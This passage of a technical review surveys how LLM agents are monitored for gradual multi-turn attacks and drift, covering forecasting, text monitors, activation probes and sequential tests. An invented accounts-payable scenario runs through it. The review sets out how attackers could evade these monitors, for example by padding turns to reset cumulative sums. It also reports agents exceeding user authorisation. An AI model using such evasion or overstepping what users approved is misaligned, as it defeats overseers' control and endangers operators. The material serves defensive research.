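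All of these tests use chat, and the attackers in them want harmful text. TRACE rates the user's intent and doesn't check actions against an original task, so it could rate a request to pay an invoice as harmless. The model also bases its assessment on context that the attacker has shaped. If it has already accepted the treasury procedure, it may treat the procedure as evidence that the request is harmless. Miah and colleagues add that an attacker who knows the format of the assessment could try to manipulate it or could avoid the 11 listed signs.

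### Forecasting when a conversation will become unsafe

*Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions* (Lin, Qian and colleagues, 2026) presents RECAST, which estimates how many turns remain before a conversation becomes unsafe. It encodes the text of each exchange as a vector. For each new exchange, it retrieves related material from recent and older turns, combines the two into a risk state, and tracks how that state changes from turn to turn.

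The output is a set of probabilities that the first unsafe turn is one, two or three turns away, plus the probability that it is further away or never comes. The risk score after turn $t$ is:

$$R_t = 1 - P(d_t > H)$$

Here $d_t$ is the number of turns remaining and $H$ is the number of turns ahead that RECAST covers, three in the main tests. If the probabilities for one, two and three turns are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the probability of nothing happening within three turns is 0.4, so the risk score is 0.6. RECAST raises an alarm when the score exceeds a chosen threshold.

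In tests, RECAST gave a warning before 88.3% of safety failures, on average 2.41 turns ahead, with a false-alarm rate of 12.3%. It added only about 48 milliseconds per turn. False alarms became more common as conversations got longer, which is a concern for agents because their sessions are often long. In conversations of up to three turns, RECAST warned of 79.4% of failures and had a false-alarm rate of 5.3%. In conversations of eight turns or more, it warned of 93.2% of failures and had a false-alarm rate of 19.3%.

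The warnings gave less protection against attacks than these figures suggest. Across three chat models and four attack methods, RECAST reduced the average attack success rate from 71.5% to 45.9%. If it had stopped 88.3% of the successful attacks, the rate would have fallen to about 8%. This may be because attackers can rephrase a message or try again after an intervention. With THRD, a defence that uses the conversation's history without forecasting, the rate was 45.7%, so these results don't show that forecasting works better than using the history alone.

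In one example from the RECAST paper, two conversations begin with questions about preventing car theft. Their risk scores stay at or below 0.11 for the first four turns, which give no reason to treat the two differently. On turn 5, one conversation shifts to vehicles' weaknesses and its score jumps to 0.85. The unsafe answer follows on turn 6. RECAST's warning was useful, but it came only after the conversation had visibly changed direction.

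In the STAC attacks, the user's last request is often the first strong evidence of harm, so there is little earlier evidence to base a forecast on. Lin and colleagues say their method is relevant to agents, but they tested it on chat. An operator who wanted to use it for the accounts-payable agent would have to train it to predict the first harmful action, such as an unverified change of bank details.

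### What a monitor should read

A monitor that reads more of a session has more evidence, but some of that text may come from the attacker or from an agent the attacker has already persuaded. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor that reads very little for this reason. In auto mode, the coding agent Claude Code works without asking the user to approve each command, and a second model checks the riskier tool calls before they run.

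This monitor reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The system removes the agent's other text because it could sway the monitor, for example with a claim that the user had implicitly approved an action. The system also removes tool results, since these may contain injected instructions. A separate check scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning to suspicious ones.

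Anthropic tested the monitor with other combinations of inputs. When it also read the agent's messages and the tool results, it performed worse on a set of actions that went beyond what the user wanted. When it read only the tool calls, it missed the fewest of these actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for.

Reading the agent's reasoning can also be of little help to a monitor. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested two text monitors on the reasoning that gpt-oss-20b wrote in 1,995 model calls, some of which leaked a secret. The researchers masked the secret in the reasoning so that the monitors couldn't simply look for it. Jev had an AUROC of 0.60, and GPT-5-nano had an AUROC of 0.36, which is worse than guessing. A probe that read the model's internal activations on the same text scored 0.93. Unlike the probe, the text monitors weren't trained on this task,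 and GPT-5-nano is a small model, so a stronger or specially trained text monitor might do better.

However, a monitor that never reads the agent's reasoning can't find premises to check there, such as the treasury procedure. Without tool results, a monitor also can't tell where a value came from. Anthropic acknowledges that its monitor can't distinguish a job number that the agent looked up from one it made up. Such a monitor would also be unable to tell that a wrong account number came from a supplier's email.

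The table applies these considerations to the accounts-payable agent.

| Input | What it can reveal | How it can mislead the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's rules | A call-back is required | The rules may not cover the case |
| User's messages | Who mentioned the exception and asked for the payment | The user may be the attacker |
| Agent's replies and reasoning | The agent relied on the treasury procedure | They may contain a persuasive justification |
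| Tool results and saved notes | Where the account number or exception came from | They may contain false facts or instructions |
| Tool calls | The exact account and amount | A harmful call may look routine |
| Facts recorded by the harness | The source is unverified and the phone system has no record of a call | The record may be incomplete |

The harness can give the monitor the source of each value without the surrounding text. In the invented case, the monitor would see that the account number came from an unverified chat message, but not the agent's explanation of why that was acceptable. The harness could then show it the reasoning trace in a second step, where the trace could raise an alarm but not cancel one. This would prevent a false justification from cancelling an alarm, though the operator would have to accept some additional false alarms.

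A later test of auto mode supports giving monitors more facts about the agent's surroundings. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the monitor more information, such as whether a code repository is public, and the monitor's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic hadn't seen, the improved monitor caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

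Delegation between agents creates a further problem for any monitor that relies on user messages. When one agent gives another a task, the second agent receives the instruction as if a user had written it, so even an unauthorised task looks legitimate. Auto mode therefore checks the task when the first agent delegates it, while the original user's messages are still available. It also reviews the second agent's actions before that agent returns its results, in case injected instructions have misled it.

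### Auto mode in practice

Auto mode's monitor works in two stages. A quick first check decides whether an action might need blocking, and errs on the side of caution. If it flags the action, the same model reads the same input again and reasons about it before deciding. Anthropic gives these results:

| Test | First check alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
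| Actions missed, out of 52 real cases where Claude went too far | 6.6% | 17% |
| Actions missed, out of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but misses more of the dangerous actions. The 17% figure is the most relevant to real use, but it comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. In other cases, the user had earlier approved only a similar action. Gradual manipulation could exploit this weakness, as in the accounts-payable case, where the attacker spends three turns creating what looks like permission. Operators can add their own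 rules to the monitor, so a company could make it block any change of bank details without a recorded call-back, whatever the user has said.

Anthropic also compared the monitor with people in a study of 1,053 paid testers, replacing one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the monitor's rate stayed the same.

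The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. The dangerous command also appeared suddenly, with no earlier conversation to make it seem acceptable. The study is therefore good evidence that people tire of approving commands, but it doesn't measure how well the monitor resists gradual manipulation.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test indirect prompt injection, using 72 scenarios with ten attempts each. No attack succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded without it, so the monitor had almost nothing to prevent. The same test is more informative about Auto-review, a similar mode in OpenAI's Codex. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the agent, attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review, which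 could change the result.

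## Detecting drift from the model's internal activations

A text monitor checks only the input and output of the agent's model. An operator that runs the model on its own computers can also monitor the model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. These sometimes contain evidence of a problem that the output doesn't show.

### What activations are

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, each list contains 4,096 numbers. The last token's list can depend on all the text before that token, so researchers often use this list to represent the whole context.

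Texts that share a property, such as a positive tone, often have activations that differ from those of other texts in a consistent direction. Researchers can estimate this direction by averaging the activations for each group and subtracting one average from the other. To score a new text, they multiply its activations by the direction, number by number, and add up the products. In a simplified example with two numbers, activations of (2, 1) and a direction of (3, −1) give a score of 2 × 3 + 1 × (−1) = 5. A linear probe is a small classifier that learns such a direction from labelled examples.

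In *Agent Safety From Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) tested whether activations reveal unsafe tool calls that guard models miss. They used pairs of trajectories with the same messages and final tool call, but in one of each pair, the called tool's description lacked information, which made the call unsafe. The outputs of three guard models were no better than chance at identifying the unsafe trajectory. A direction in the guard models' activations identified it in up to 94% of pairs, and a direction in general-purpose models' activations did so in up to 98%. When they instead shortened the description of a tool the agent never called, accuracy was close to chance, so the direction wasn't simply detecting missing text.

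The direction for unsafe tool use was also nearly orthogonal to the direction for harmful content. A probe trained only on harmful text could therefore miss an unauthorised payment.

Jiao and Anderson then built a detector, TACIT, from such probes. They measured it by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless trajectories. The best version scored 86.2%, compared with 62.3% for the strongest open guard model. When they excluded each test benchmark from the training data, TACIT scored 65.7% and the guard model 61.1%, so most of the advantage disappeared. TACIT also classifies trajectories only after they are complete, which is too late to stop a harmful action such as a payment.

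### Comparing activations before and after a document

An earlier system, TaskTracker, looks for the change that new material causes. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, record the last token's activations twice, once when the model has read only the user's task and once when it has also read a retrieved document. Both times, a fixed prompt asks the model to list the requests it is about to carry out. The difference is:

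$$\Delta = h(\text{task and document}) - h(\text{task})$$

A linear probe learns to distinguish clean documents from documents with an inserted instruction by how each changes the model's activations. The task's own activations are subtracted out, so the same probe can work for many tasks.

On six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, the best probes had an AUROC of at least 0.99. The probes had been trained only on ordinary inserted tasks, but the test attacks included jailbreaks and malicious instructions. In one model, the probe could also distinguish a question addressed to the model from the same question occurring naturally in the text. On a harder private dataset with longer documents and subtler instructions, a probe scored 0.934, slightly below a commercial classifier at 0.959. After training on similar data, the probe scored 0.989.

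Like AgentSentry, TaskTracker treats the user's request as trusted and checks for inserted instructions, so it could miss both the accounts-payable attack and a wrong account number in a supplier's email. It also compares only the activations from before and after the model processes a piece of material, and does not add up small changes over a session.

### How DART adds up the changes

Wang and colleagues designed DART to detect drift by measuring how the model's activations shift with each new context segment, whether a user message, a tool result or a retrieved memory.

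Let $h_i$ be the last token's activations at one chosen layer before segment $i$ arrives, and $h_{i+1}$ the activations afterwards. The change is called a transition:

$$\delta_i = h_{i+1} - h_i$$

DART compares this transition with a safety direction $u$, which the researchers estimate from harmful and harmless trajectories. The segment's score is:

$$r_i = \delta_i \cdot u$$

A positive score means that the segment moved the activations towards those typical of harmful trajectories. DART adds up the scores of all segments so far:

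$$A_t = \sum_{i \le t} r_i = (h_{t+1} - h_0) \cdot u$$

Here $h_0$ represents the system prompt alone. The second form follows because the intermediate states cancel. With three segments, the transitions $h_1 - h_0$, $h_2 - h_1$ and $h_3 - h_2$ add up to $h_3 - h_0$. The running sum therefore measures how far the session has moved the model in the unsafe direction. Several small steps can add up to the same total as one large step.

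DART raises an alarm when $A_t$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. To set this threshold, the researchers run the monitor on harmless sessions and choose a value that $A_t$ never exceeds in 90% of them. This gives a target false-alarm rate of 10%, though the actual rate on new sessions can differ.

DART then attributes the alarm to the segment with the largest score so far. Suppose four segments score 1, 2, 6 and 1, and the threshold is 9.5. The running sums are 1, 3, 9 and 10, so the fourth segment triggers the alarm, but DART attributes it to the third. The harness could look up the third segment's source in its records.

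The attribution can be off by one segment, because DART counts the agent's own text together with the segment that follows it. In the accounts-payable case, any shift caused by the agent's agreement on turn 3 would count toward the score for the user's message on turn 4.

DART checks the sum after a segment arrives and before the agent chooses its next action, so even an alarm on turn 5 could come before the agent changes the bank details.

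### Why a plain sum fails

Harmless segments also move the activations, and in a plain sum these movements can add up until they hide the attack. The table shows an invented session in which each activation vector has only two numbers. The plain direction is (−2, 1), each harmless segment causes the same transition, and the fourth segment is harmful.

| Segment | Transition | Plain score | Plain sum | Corrected score | Corrected sum |
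|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 0) | −6 | −6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | (3, 0) | −6 | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | (3, 0) | −6 | −18 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 (harmful) | (3, 16) | +10 | −8 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | (3, 0) | −6 | −14 | 0 | 16 |

The harmful segment has by far the highest plain score, but the plain sum peaks on the first segment, at −6. A session with five harmless segments would also peak at −6, so no threshold on the peak could separate the two sessions.

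The same thing happened in a diagnostic test by Wang and colleagues on ASEval, the benchmark that hides a few harmful segments among harmless ones. Harmless segments scored about −6 on average for Qwen3-8B and −28 for Qwen3-32B. In all 40 harmful runs on each model, the plain sum peaked on the opening segment, although the first harmful segment appeared around the fourth turn on average.

DART corrects the direction before using it. Let $w$ be the plain direction and $m$ the average harmless transition, scaled to length 1. The first step removes the part of $w$ that points along $m$:

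$$u = w - (w \cdot m)\,m$$

In the example, $w$ is (−2, 1) and $m$ is (1, 0), so $w \cdot m$ is −2 and $u$ is (0, 1). Every harmless segment now scores 0, the harmful one scores 16, and the sum rises when the harmful segment arrives.

Harmless segments vary around their average, and these variations can also add up, so the second step removes from $u$ the directions in which harmless transitions vary most. For Qwen3-8B on ASEval, the plain direction had an AUROC of 0.71. Removing only the average raised this to 0.75 but led to false alarms in 20% of harmless sessions. Removing one further direction raised it to 0.91 with no false alarms, and removing 16 in total raised it to 0.96.

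Much of what the correction removes reflects ordinary tool use, such as how far into the session a segment arrives, whether it comes from a user or a tool, and which tool produced it. The correction barely changed how well the direction recognised individual harmful segments (AUROC 0.70 before, 0.69 after). The improvement came from stopping harmless movements from building up in the sum.

### How many attacks DART caught

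Wang and colleagues tested DART on six open-weight models using ASEval and MT-AgentRisk, two benchmarks in which every turn advances the attack. For each model and benchmark, they estimated the direction from 30 harmful and 30 harmless trajectories, set the threshold using 40 harmless trajectories, and tested the monitor on 40 harmful and 40 harmless ones.

| Model | ASEval attacks caught: plain sum | ASEval attacks caught: corrected sum | MT-AgentRisk false alarms: corrected sum |
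|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33% | 78% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 75% | 5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7% | 75% | 5% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 40% | 60% | 28% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12% | 85% | 17% |
| Qwen3-32B | 10% | 78% | 17% |

With the corrected sum, DART caught every attack on MT-AgentRisk, with an average false-alarm rate of 12%. It raised no false alarms on ASEval.

DART's perfect catch rate on MT-AgentRisk is little evidence that it can detect a slow build-up. The plain sum also caught every attack there, and many alarms came after only one segment, before there was anything to add up. ASEval is a harder test because only about a quarter of the segments carry the attack.

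The tests are also small. A detector that catches 40 out of 40 attacks could still have a true catch rate of about 91%, and one that raises no false alarms in 40 sessions could have a true false-alarm rate of up to 9%. The catch rates on ASEval have a margin of error of roughly 13 percentage points.

Some of the detections were partly luck, because harmless material triggered them. Among the flagged ASEval runs with reported timing, 13% to 16% crossed the threshold before the first harmful segment arrived. These would have been false alarms if the attack had never come.

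On ASEval, for five of the six models, the segment with the largest attribution score was part of the attack in 78% to 83% of cases, compared with 22% to 30% by chance.

### The reminder after an alarm

After an alarm, DART adds a reminder to the context and lets the agent continue. The reminder quotes the highest-scoring segment. If that segment is a user message, the reminder warns that the conversation is building towards an unsafe outcome and tells the agent to refuse. If the segment is a document or tool result, the reminder tells the agent to treat it as untrusted data.

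With DART, the average attack success rate fell from 84% to 25% on MT-AgentRisk and from 97% to 52% on ASEval. The share of harmless sessions that ended without a refusal fell from 93% to 85% on MT-AgentRisk and stayed at 97% on ASEval.

However, Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever the agent's final response did not refuse. An accounts-payable agent that paid the invoice and then refused a follow-up question would count as having resisted the attack, while one that tried to pay but failed would not. The results are therefore better evidence that the reminder causes refusals than that it prevents harmful actions.

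Many attacks succeeded even after DART had detected them. DART detected every attack on MT-AgentRisk, but with the reminder, about half still succeeded against Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, while none did against Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 24B. On ASEval, DART missed about a quarter of the attacks, but it had detected at least half of those that succeeded.

The reminder did better than ToolShield, the defence that Li, Yu and colleagues released with MT-AgentRisk. ToolShield explores the agent's tools in advance, writes safety advice for each one and keeps that advice in the context throughout the session. In tests by Wang and colleagues, it reduced attack success on MT-AgentRisk from 84% to 55%, and 91% of harmless sessions ended without a refusal. ToolShield's developers found a similar reduction, so the comparison seems fair. However, DART had an advantage because it learned its direction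 from other attacks in the same benchmark.

A reminder that quotes the suspicious segment can make attacks on smaller models more likely to succeed. In one test of indirect prompt injection, it raised the success rate of 15 data-stealing attacks on Qwen3-8B from 33% to 87%. Wang and colleagues think the model treated the quoted instruction as a new request. When they instead replaced the suspicious segment with a placeholder, attack success was at most 9% on every model tested. Replacing the segment works less well against a decomposition attack, because the remaining turns still contain most of the harmful task.

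### What the safety direction detects

In a test by Wang and colleagues, a high DART score mainly indicated that someone had inserted an instruction, whether or not the instruction was harmful. The test used Qwen3-8B and a direction estimated from prompt injection attacks. At the threshold used, the monitor flagged 100% of malicious inserted instructions and 98% of harmless ones with the same wording around them. It never flagged a long harmless text that contained no instruction. The activations do contain some information about harm, because a direction trained for that purpose could separate harmful goals from harmless ones.

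A supplier's legitimate request to quote a reference number could therefore trigger a false alarm, and a false fact might go undetected. The direction for MT-AgentRisk comes from different attacks, so it may respond to other features.

DART also works poorly when the agent makes a bad decision without being attacked. On Agent-SafetyBench, which includes cases such as an agent sharing a confidential file outside the company, the same approach had an AUROC of only 0.65 to 0.71 for the more capable models. The harmful tool calls looked much like ordinary ones in the activations, so DART would probably be a poor way to detect authorization drift. Jiao and Anderson found a much clearer signal for unsafe tool use, but they compared pairs of trajectories that differed in only one detail, which makes the signal easier to isolate.

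### Reading the text with a second model

An operator whose agent runs on a closed commercial model can't read that model's activations. *TRACES* (Li, Li et al., 2026) avoids this problem by giving the trajectory's text to a separate open-weight model and reading that model's activations instead. The paper tests Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-4B as observers.

TRACES has two stages. First, it compares the observer's activations at each step with a learned set of recurring patterns, which the researchers call mechanisms. One such pattern might be a series of searches whose results don't match the request. A small neural network then tracks how these patterns change and estimates the probability that the trajectory will turn out unsafe:

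$$q_t = P(\text{unsafe} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ describes step $t$, including the observer's activations and the patterns found in them. The network uses both the current step and how it differs from the previous one.

The training data needs only one label per trajectory, safe or unsafe, which avoids the work of labelling every step. For safe trajectories, training pushes the risk score down at every step. For unsafe ones, it puts more weight on later steps than on early ones and rewards the network for giving later steps higher scores. Scores for unsafe trajectories therefore tend to rise partly because of the training, so a rising score doesn't prove that the danger increased at that point.

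The table shows results for the Qwen3-4B observer on four test sets. Early ranking measures how well the risk scores separate unsafe trajectories from safe ones before the trajectories end. A monitor that gave every trajectory the same score would get 50.

| Test set | Unsafe trajectories caught by the end | Caught before the end | Early ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | 93.9% | 47.5% | 82.2 |
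| ASSE-Safety | 92.6% | 34.5% | 76.9 |
| ASSE-Strict | 92.6% | 34.9% | 77.0 |
| ASSE-Security | 95.0% | 56.3% | 96.9 |

TRACES caught more than nine in ten unsafe trajectories by the time they ended, but only about a third to just over half before then. Some of these early alarms may still have come after the harmful action, so the early catch rate is an upper limit on how often TRACES gave a useful warning.

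A bad monitor can also have a high early catch rate. On ATBench, Qwen3-4B used as an ordinary text monitor caught 53.7% of unsafe trajectories early, more than TRACES did with the same model. But its early ranking was exactly 50, which suggests that it did not distinguish safe trajectories from unsafe ones. TRACES had the best early ranking on all four test sets, which is better evidence than the catch rate that it detects something about unsafe trajectories before they finish.

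An observer model's activations show how that model processes the text, so they can't reveal anything about the agent's own computation that doesn't appear in the text.

### Whether the signal survives a conversation

DART and TRACES both assume that a conversation leaves usable evidence in the activations as it develops. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026) supports this assumption. The paper compares activations in harmful and harmless conversations, using three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three automated attack methods, including Crescendo.

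The two became easier to distinguish as the conversations continued, especially in the middle and later layers. They were usually easiest to distinguish when the model had the full conversation, and harder when the researchers removed the earlier turns or combined everything into one message. The earlier turns therefore added information that wasn't in the latest message.

Husieva and Alvarez also found that the direction for harmfulness was only weakly related to a direction that separates successful attacks from failed ones. A model's activations can therefore show that a conversation is harmful even when the model goes on to comply. This would help a monitor, because persuading the model to comply wouldn't necessarily make the harmfulness undetectable in its activations.

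However, the signal was weaker in the early turns, when a warning would be most valuable. The researchers suggest that the signal may grow because later messages express the harmful goal more openly. If so, it might not grow in the same way in the accounts-payable case. The directions also differed between attack methods, and a direction learned from one method generally worked less well on another.

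Sheta and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion using a related signal, the gradient, which is how each of a model's parameters would have to change to make a certain output more likely. Their detector adds a compliant reply beginning with "Sure" to the user's messages and calculates the gradient for that reply. It then compares this gradient with the average one for a set of known unsafe prompts and treats high similarity as a sign of danger.

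One study scored each conversation by its highest-scoring group of consecutive user messages. The attacks were 537 jailbreak conversations written by people, and the target was Llama 3.1 8B. With groups of three messages, the AUROC was 0.98 when the harmless conversations were synthetic, but 0.76 when they were 2,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection. A threshold that flagged 8.7% of the harmless synthetic conversations flagged 90.9% of the real ones. Real users write about sensitive subjects, play roles and give odd instructions, all of which can resemble an attack.

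On the real conversations, this detector's AUROC fell from 0.81 when it scored one message at a time to 0.74 when it scored all the user's messages together. Sheta and colleagues think harmless messages diluted the signal. On another model, Qwen2.5 7B, the full history worked best, but the AUROC was still only 0.59.

The detector did no better than chance on 149 successful Crescendo attacks. Its AUROC was 0.50 with single messages and 0.31 with groups of three, where it usually scored the attacks lower than ordinary conversations. The attacker's messages in successful Crescendo attacks tend to be polite and neutral, and the harmful content appears in the model's replies, which this detector doesn't process.

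These results don't directly contradict those of Husieva and Alvarez, because the two studies differ in method and test data, although both include Crescendo attacks on Llama 3.1 8B. Husieva and Alvarez used activations rather than gradients and learned some of their directions from multi-turn attacks, while Sheta and colleagues trained their detector on single prompts. Husieva and Alvarez also compared the attacks with harmless conversations generated for the study. Their signal might weaken too if the attacks were compared with real users' conversations.

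The two studies that tried to remove harmless variation had opposite results. The correction made DART much better on ASEval, but when Sheta and colleagues removed directions typical of harmless conversations from their gradients, the AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.70 in a small trial. Removing harmless variation can also remove part of the attack signal, so an operator would have to test the correction on its own agent. DART's harmless test sessions came from the benchmarks, so its results on ordinary business sessions could be worse.

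### Access, fitting and adaptive attackers

DART needs access to the agent's activations, so an operator can use it only if the operator runs the model itself or the model's provider cooperates. A provider could run such a monitor for its customers, but would need examples of what counts as harmful in each customer's work. DART requires little computation. It took between 0.14 and 0.56 seconds per segment in the tests, and could take less if it reused activations the agent's model had already computed.

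Each model also needs its own safety direction, because different models represent the same text with different numbers. An operator that replaced Qwen3-14B with Qwen3-32B would have to estimate the direction and set the threshold again. Even a new version of the same model would need a new test. The direction seems to transfer better between tasks than between models. Wang and colleagues learned a direction for prompt injection from three sets of tools and tested it on a fourth. The average AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.96, depending on the model.

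The accounts-payable operator would need harmful sessions to train the monitor on, and would probably have few real ones. It could create some by having testers attack a copy of the agent. The differences between attack methods suggest that it should use several kinds of attack. It should also test the monitor on a kind left out of the training data.

Attackers who know about the monitor are a further problem. Sheta and colleagues exclude them from their study, and Wang and colleagues don't test DART against them. DART's running sum depends only on where the activations started and where they are now, so an attacker could offset earlier suspicious segments by adding harmless-looking material that moves the activations back. An attacker without access to the activations might find such material by trial and error if the agent's replies showed when an alarm had gone off. The operator could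 make this harder by keeping the monitor's scores private and limiting attempts, but neither measure would help much if the attacker could practise on a copy of the same open-weight model.

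## Setting the alarm and stopping the action in time

An operator with a working monitor still has to decide how much evidence should trigger an alarm and what should happen when it goes off. A lower threshold leaves more time to stop the agent but interrupts more harmless sessions. Because few sessions contain attacks, even a small false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than correct ones.

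### When attacks are rare

Suppose a company's agents run 10,000 sessions, and 10 of them contain an attack. A monitor catches all 10, with a 12% false-alarm rate, the average for DART on MT-AgentRisk. It would also flag about 1,199 of the 9,990 harmless sessions, so under 1% of its alarms would point to an attack. At five minutes per alarm, a reviewer would spend about 100 hours finding the 10 attacks.

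This problem doesn't show up in benchmarks that contain as many harmful sessions as harmless ones. In a test with 40 of each, the same monitor would raise about 45 alarms, 40 of them real. For half of its alarms to be real in the 10,000 sessions, the monitor would need a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

A slower second monitor could read only the flagged sessions. If it confirmed 80% of the attacks and 5% of the harmless sessions, 8 real alarms and about 60 false ones would remain. This assumes the two monitors make unrelated mistakes. If the same odd requests trigger false alarms in both, more false alarms would remain.

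False alarms also build up within a session. A monitor with a 1% chance of a false alarm at each step would flag about a third of harmless 40-step sessions if its errors were independent. The operator therefore needs to choose the threshold based on the false alarm rate per session rather than per step.

### Adding up weak signals

The cumulative-sum test, which E. S. Page published in 1954 for continuous inspection, combines many weak signals into one alarm. If $x_t$ is the risk score for turn $t$, the running sum is:

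$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - k)$$

The sum $S_t$ starts at zero. The allowance $k$ is slightly above an ordinary turn's score, so only scores above $k$ increase the sum. The monitor raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold $h$.

Suppose a monitor gives the five accounts-payable turns the scores below, and $k$ is 0.25.

| Turn | Score | Score minus $k$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Asks about payment terms | 0.1 | −0.15 | 0 |
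| 2. Mentions the treasury procedure | 0.2 | −0.05 | 0 |
| 3. Gets the agent to accept the exception | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 4. Suggests saving a note | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 5. Asks for the change and payment | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

With $h = 0.7$, the monitor raises the alarm on turn 5. That is early enough to stop the tool call only if the monitor runs after the user's message arrives and before the harness runs the call. With $h = 0.3$, it raises the alarm on turn 4, when the agent is about to save the note. A filter that needs a score of 0.8 on a single turn never raises an alarm.

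The allowance also keeps the sum from growing over a long harmless conversation. Fourteen messages that score 0.1 each have a plain total of 1.4, but with the allowance the sum stays at zero. Because the sum can't fall below zero, an attacker can't use a long, harmless opening to offset later suspicious turns.

An attacker can still lower the sum by following suspicious turns with harmless ones. Three routine questions between turns 4 and 5, each scoring 0.1, would bring the sum from 0.40 to zero. Turn 5 would then raise it to only 0.35, and a monitor with $h = 0.7$ would miss the attack. An attacker who kept every turn below 0.25 would never raise the sum.

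### Tests by betting

Operators usually set the alarm threshold $h$ by running the monitor on harmless sessions and choosing a value that few of those sessions exceed. Testing by betting instead gives a mathematical bound on false alarms, which holds even if the monitor checks after every step.

The monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money and, before each step, bets that the next observation will look abnormal. Under the rules, no betting strategy makes money on average while everything is normal. If the monitor makes a lot of money, something has probably changed.

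Suppose a simple check flags 10% of steps in harmless sessions, and the monitor bets that the rate has risen to 50%. Each flagged step multiplies the monitor's money by 0.5/0.1, or 5, and each unflagged step multiplies it by 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. In a harmless session, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × (0.5/0.9), which is 1. If the money starts at 1, the chance that it ever reaches 20 in such a session is therefore at most 1 in 20, however long the session lasts.

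A single bet loses money during a harmless opening and has to win it back. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, use a version that adds a fresh unit at every step, in case the change starts there:

$$M_t = (1 + M_{t-1}) \times b_t$$

$M_t$ is the total money after step $t$, $b_t$ is the multiplier for that step, and $M_0$ is zero. The table compares the two versions on the accounts-payable session if the check flags turns 3 to 5.

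| Turn | Flagged | Single bet | Fresh unit each turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 2 | No | 0.31 | 0.86 |
| 3 | Yes | 1.5 | 9.3 |
| 4 | Yes | 7.7 | 52 |
| 5 | Yes | 39 | 263 |

With a threshold of 20, the single bet raises an alarm on turn 5 and the version with fresh units raises one on turn 4. But the version with fresh units has a weaker guarantee, that a false alarm takes at least 20 harmless steps on average. An agent with long sessions could have a false alarm in most of them. Raising the threshold to 1,000 would guarantee an average of at least 1,000 steps, but the attack would end before the monitor raised an alarm.

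Zhou and colleagues let the monitor change its bets as it learns what the shift looks like. The monitor compares each new observation with a set of normal examples, so its guarantee is only approximate, though 30 examples were enough in their experiments. On three streams of real text and images, including data from an AI system that writes clinical notes, adaptive monitors detected changes faster than fixed ones at the same false-alarm level.

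Their method assumes that observations are independent until the change and that the normal examples contain no attacks. Agent sessions can break both assumptions. Xie (2026) points out in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that users adapt to earlier responses and that tools create feedback loops. In the invented session, the request to save a note depends on the agent's agreement one turn earlier.

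The single bet allows some dependence between flags, but only if the chance of a flag in a harmless session never exceeds 10%, whatever has happened so far. A clerk who honestly asks about one exception will probably ask a follow-up question. If the chance of a second flag is 40%, the average multiplier for that step is 2.3 instead of 1, so the bet grows on average even though the clerk is honest.

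### How much warning monitors give

Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, tested a monitor that uses cumulative sums on agents. The monitor turns each step into numbers that describe the step's text, the model's uncertainty and the tool use. It learns from healthy runs to predict the next step, and a cumulative sum adds up the differences between the predicted and actual steps.

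In a simulator, the alarms came 4.6 steps early on average. But the simulator generated the monitor's input directly, without a language model, so this result is weak evidence about real agents. With real agents, the monitor caught 66% to 86% of abrupt goal changes in four of five datasets. None of the monitors that looked for surprising steps caught slow goal drift. A cumulative sum works only if individual steps provide some evidence, and in a gradual attack each step may be easy to predict from the one before.

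There may also be little time for a warning. In AFTraj-2K, a collection of agent runs from another project, 61% of the 771 failed runs ended within three steps of the first error. With a threshold meant to give a 5% false-alarm rate, the monitor detected only 4.8% of the failures.

The threshold depends heavily on the agent's model. Dubey calibrated the monitor on Qwen2.5 7B and then used it on Llama 3.1 8B for the same kinds of task. On Llama, the monitor flagged 75% of healthy runs and had an AUROC of 0.53, close to guessing. Recalibrating it on Llama's own runs raised the AUROC to 0.89.

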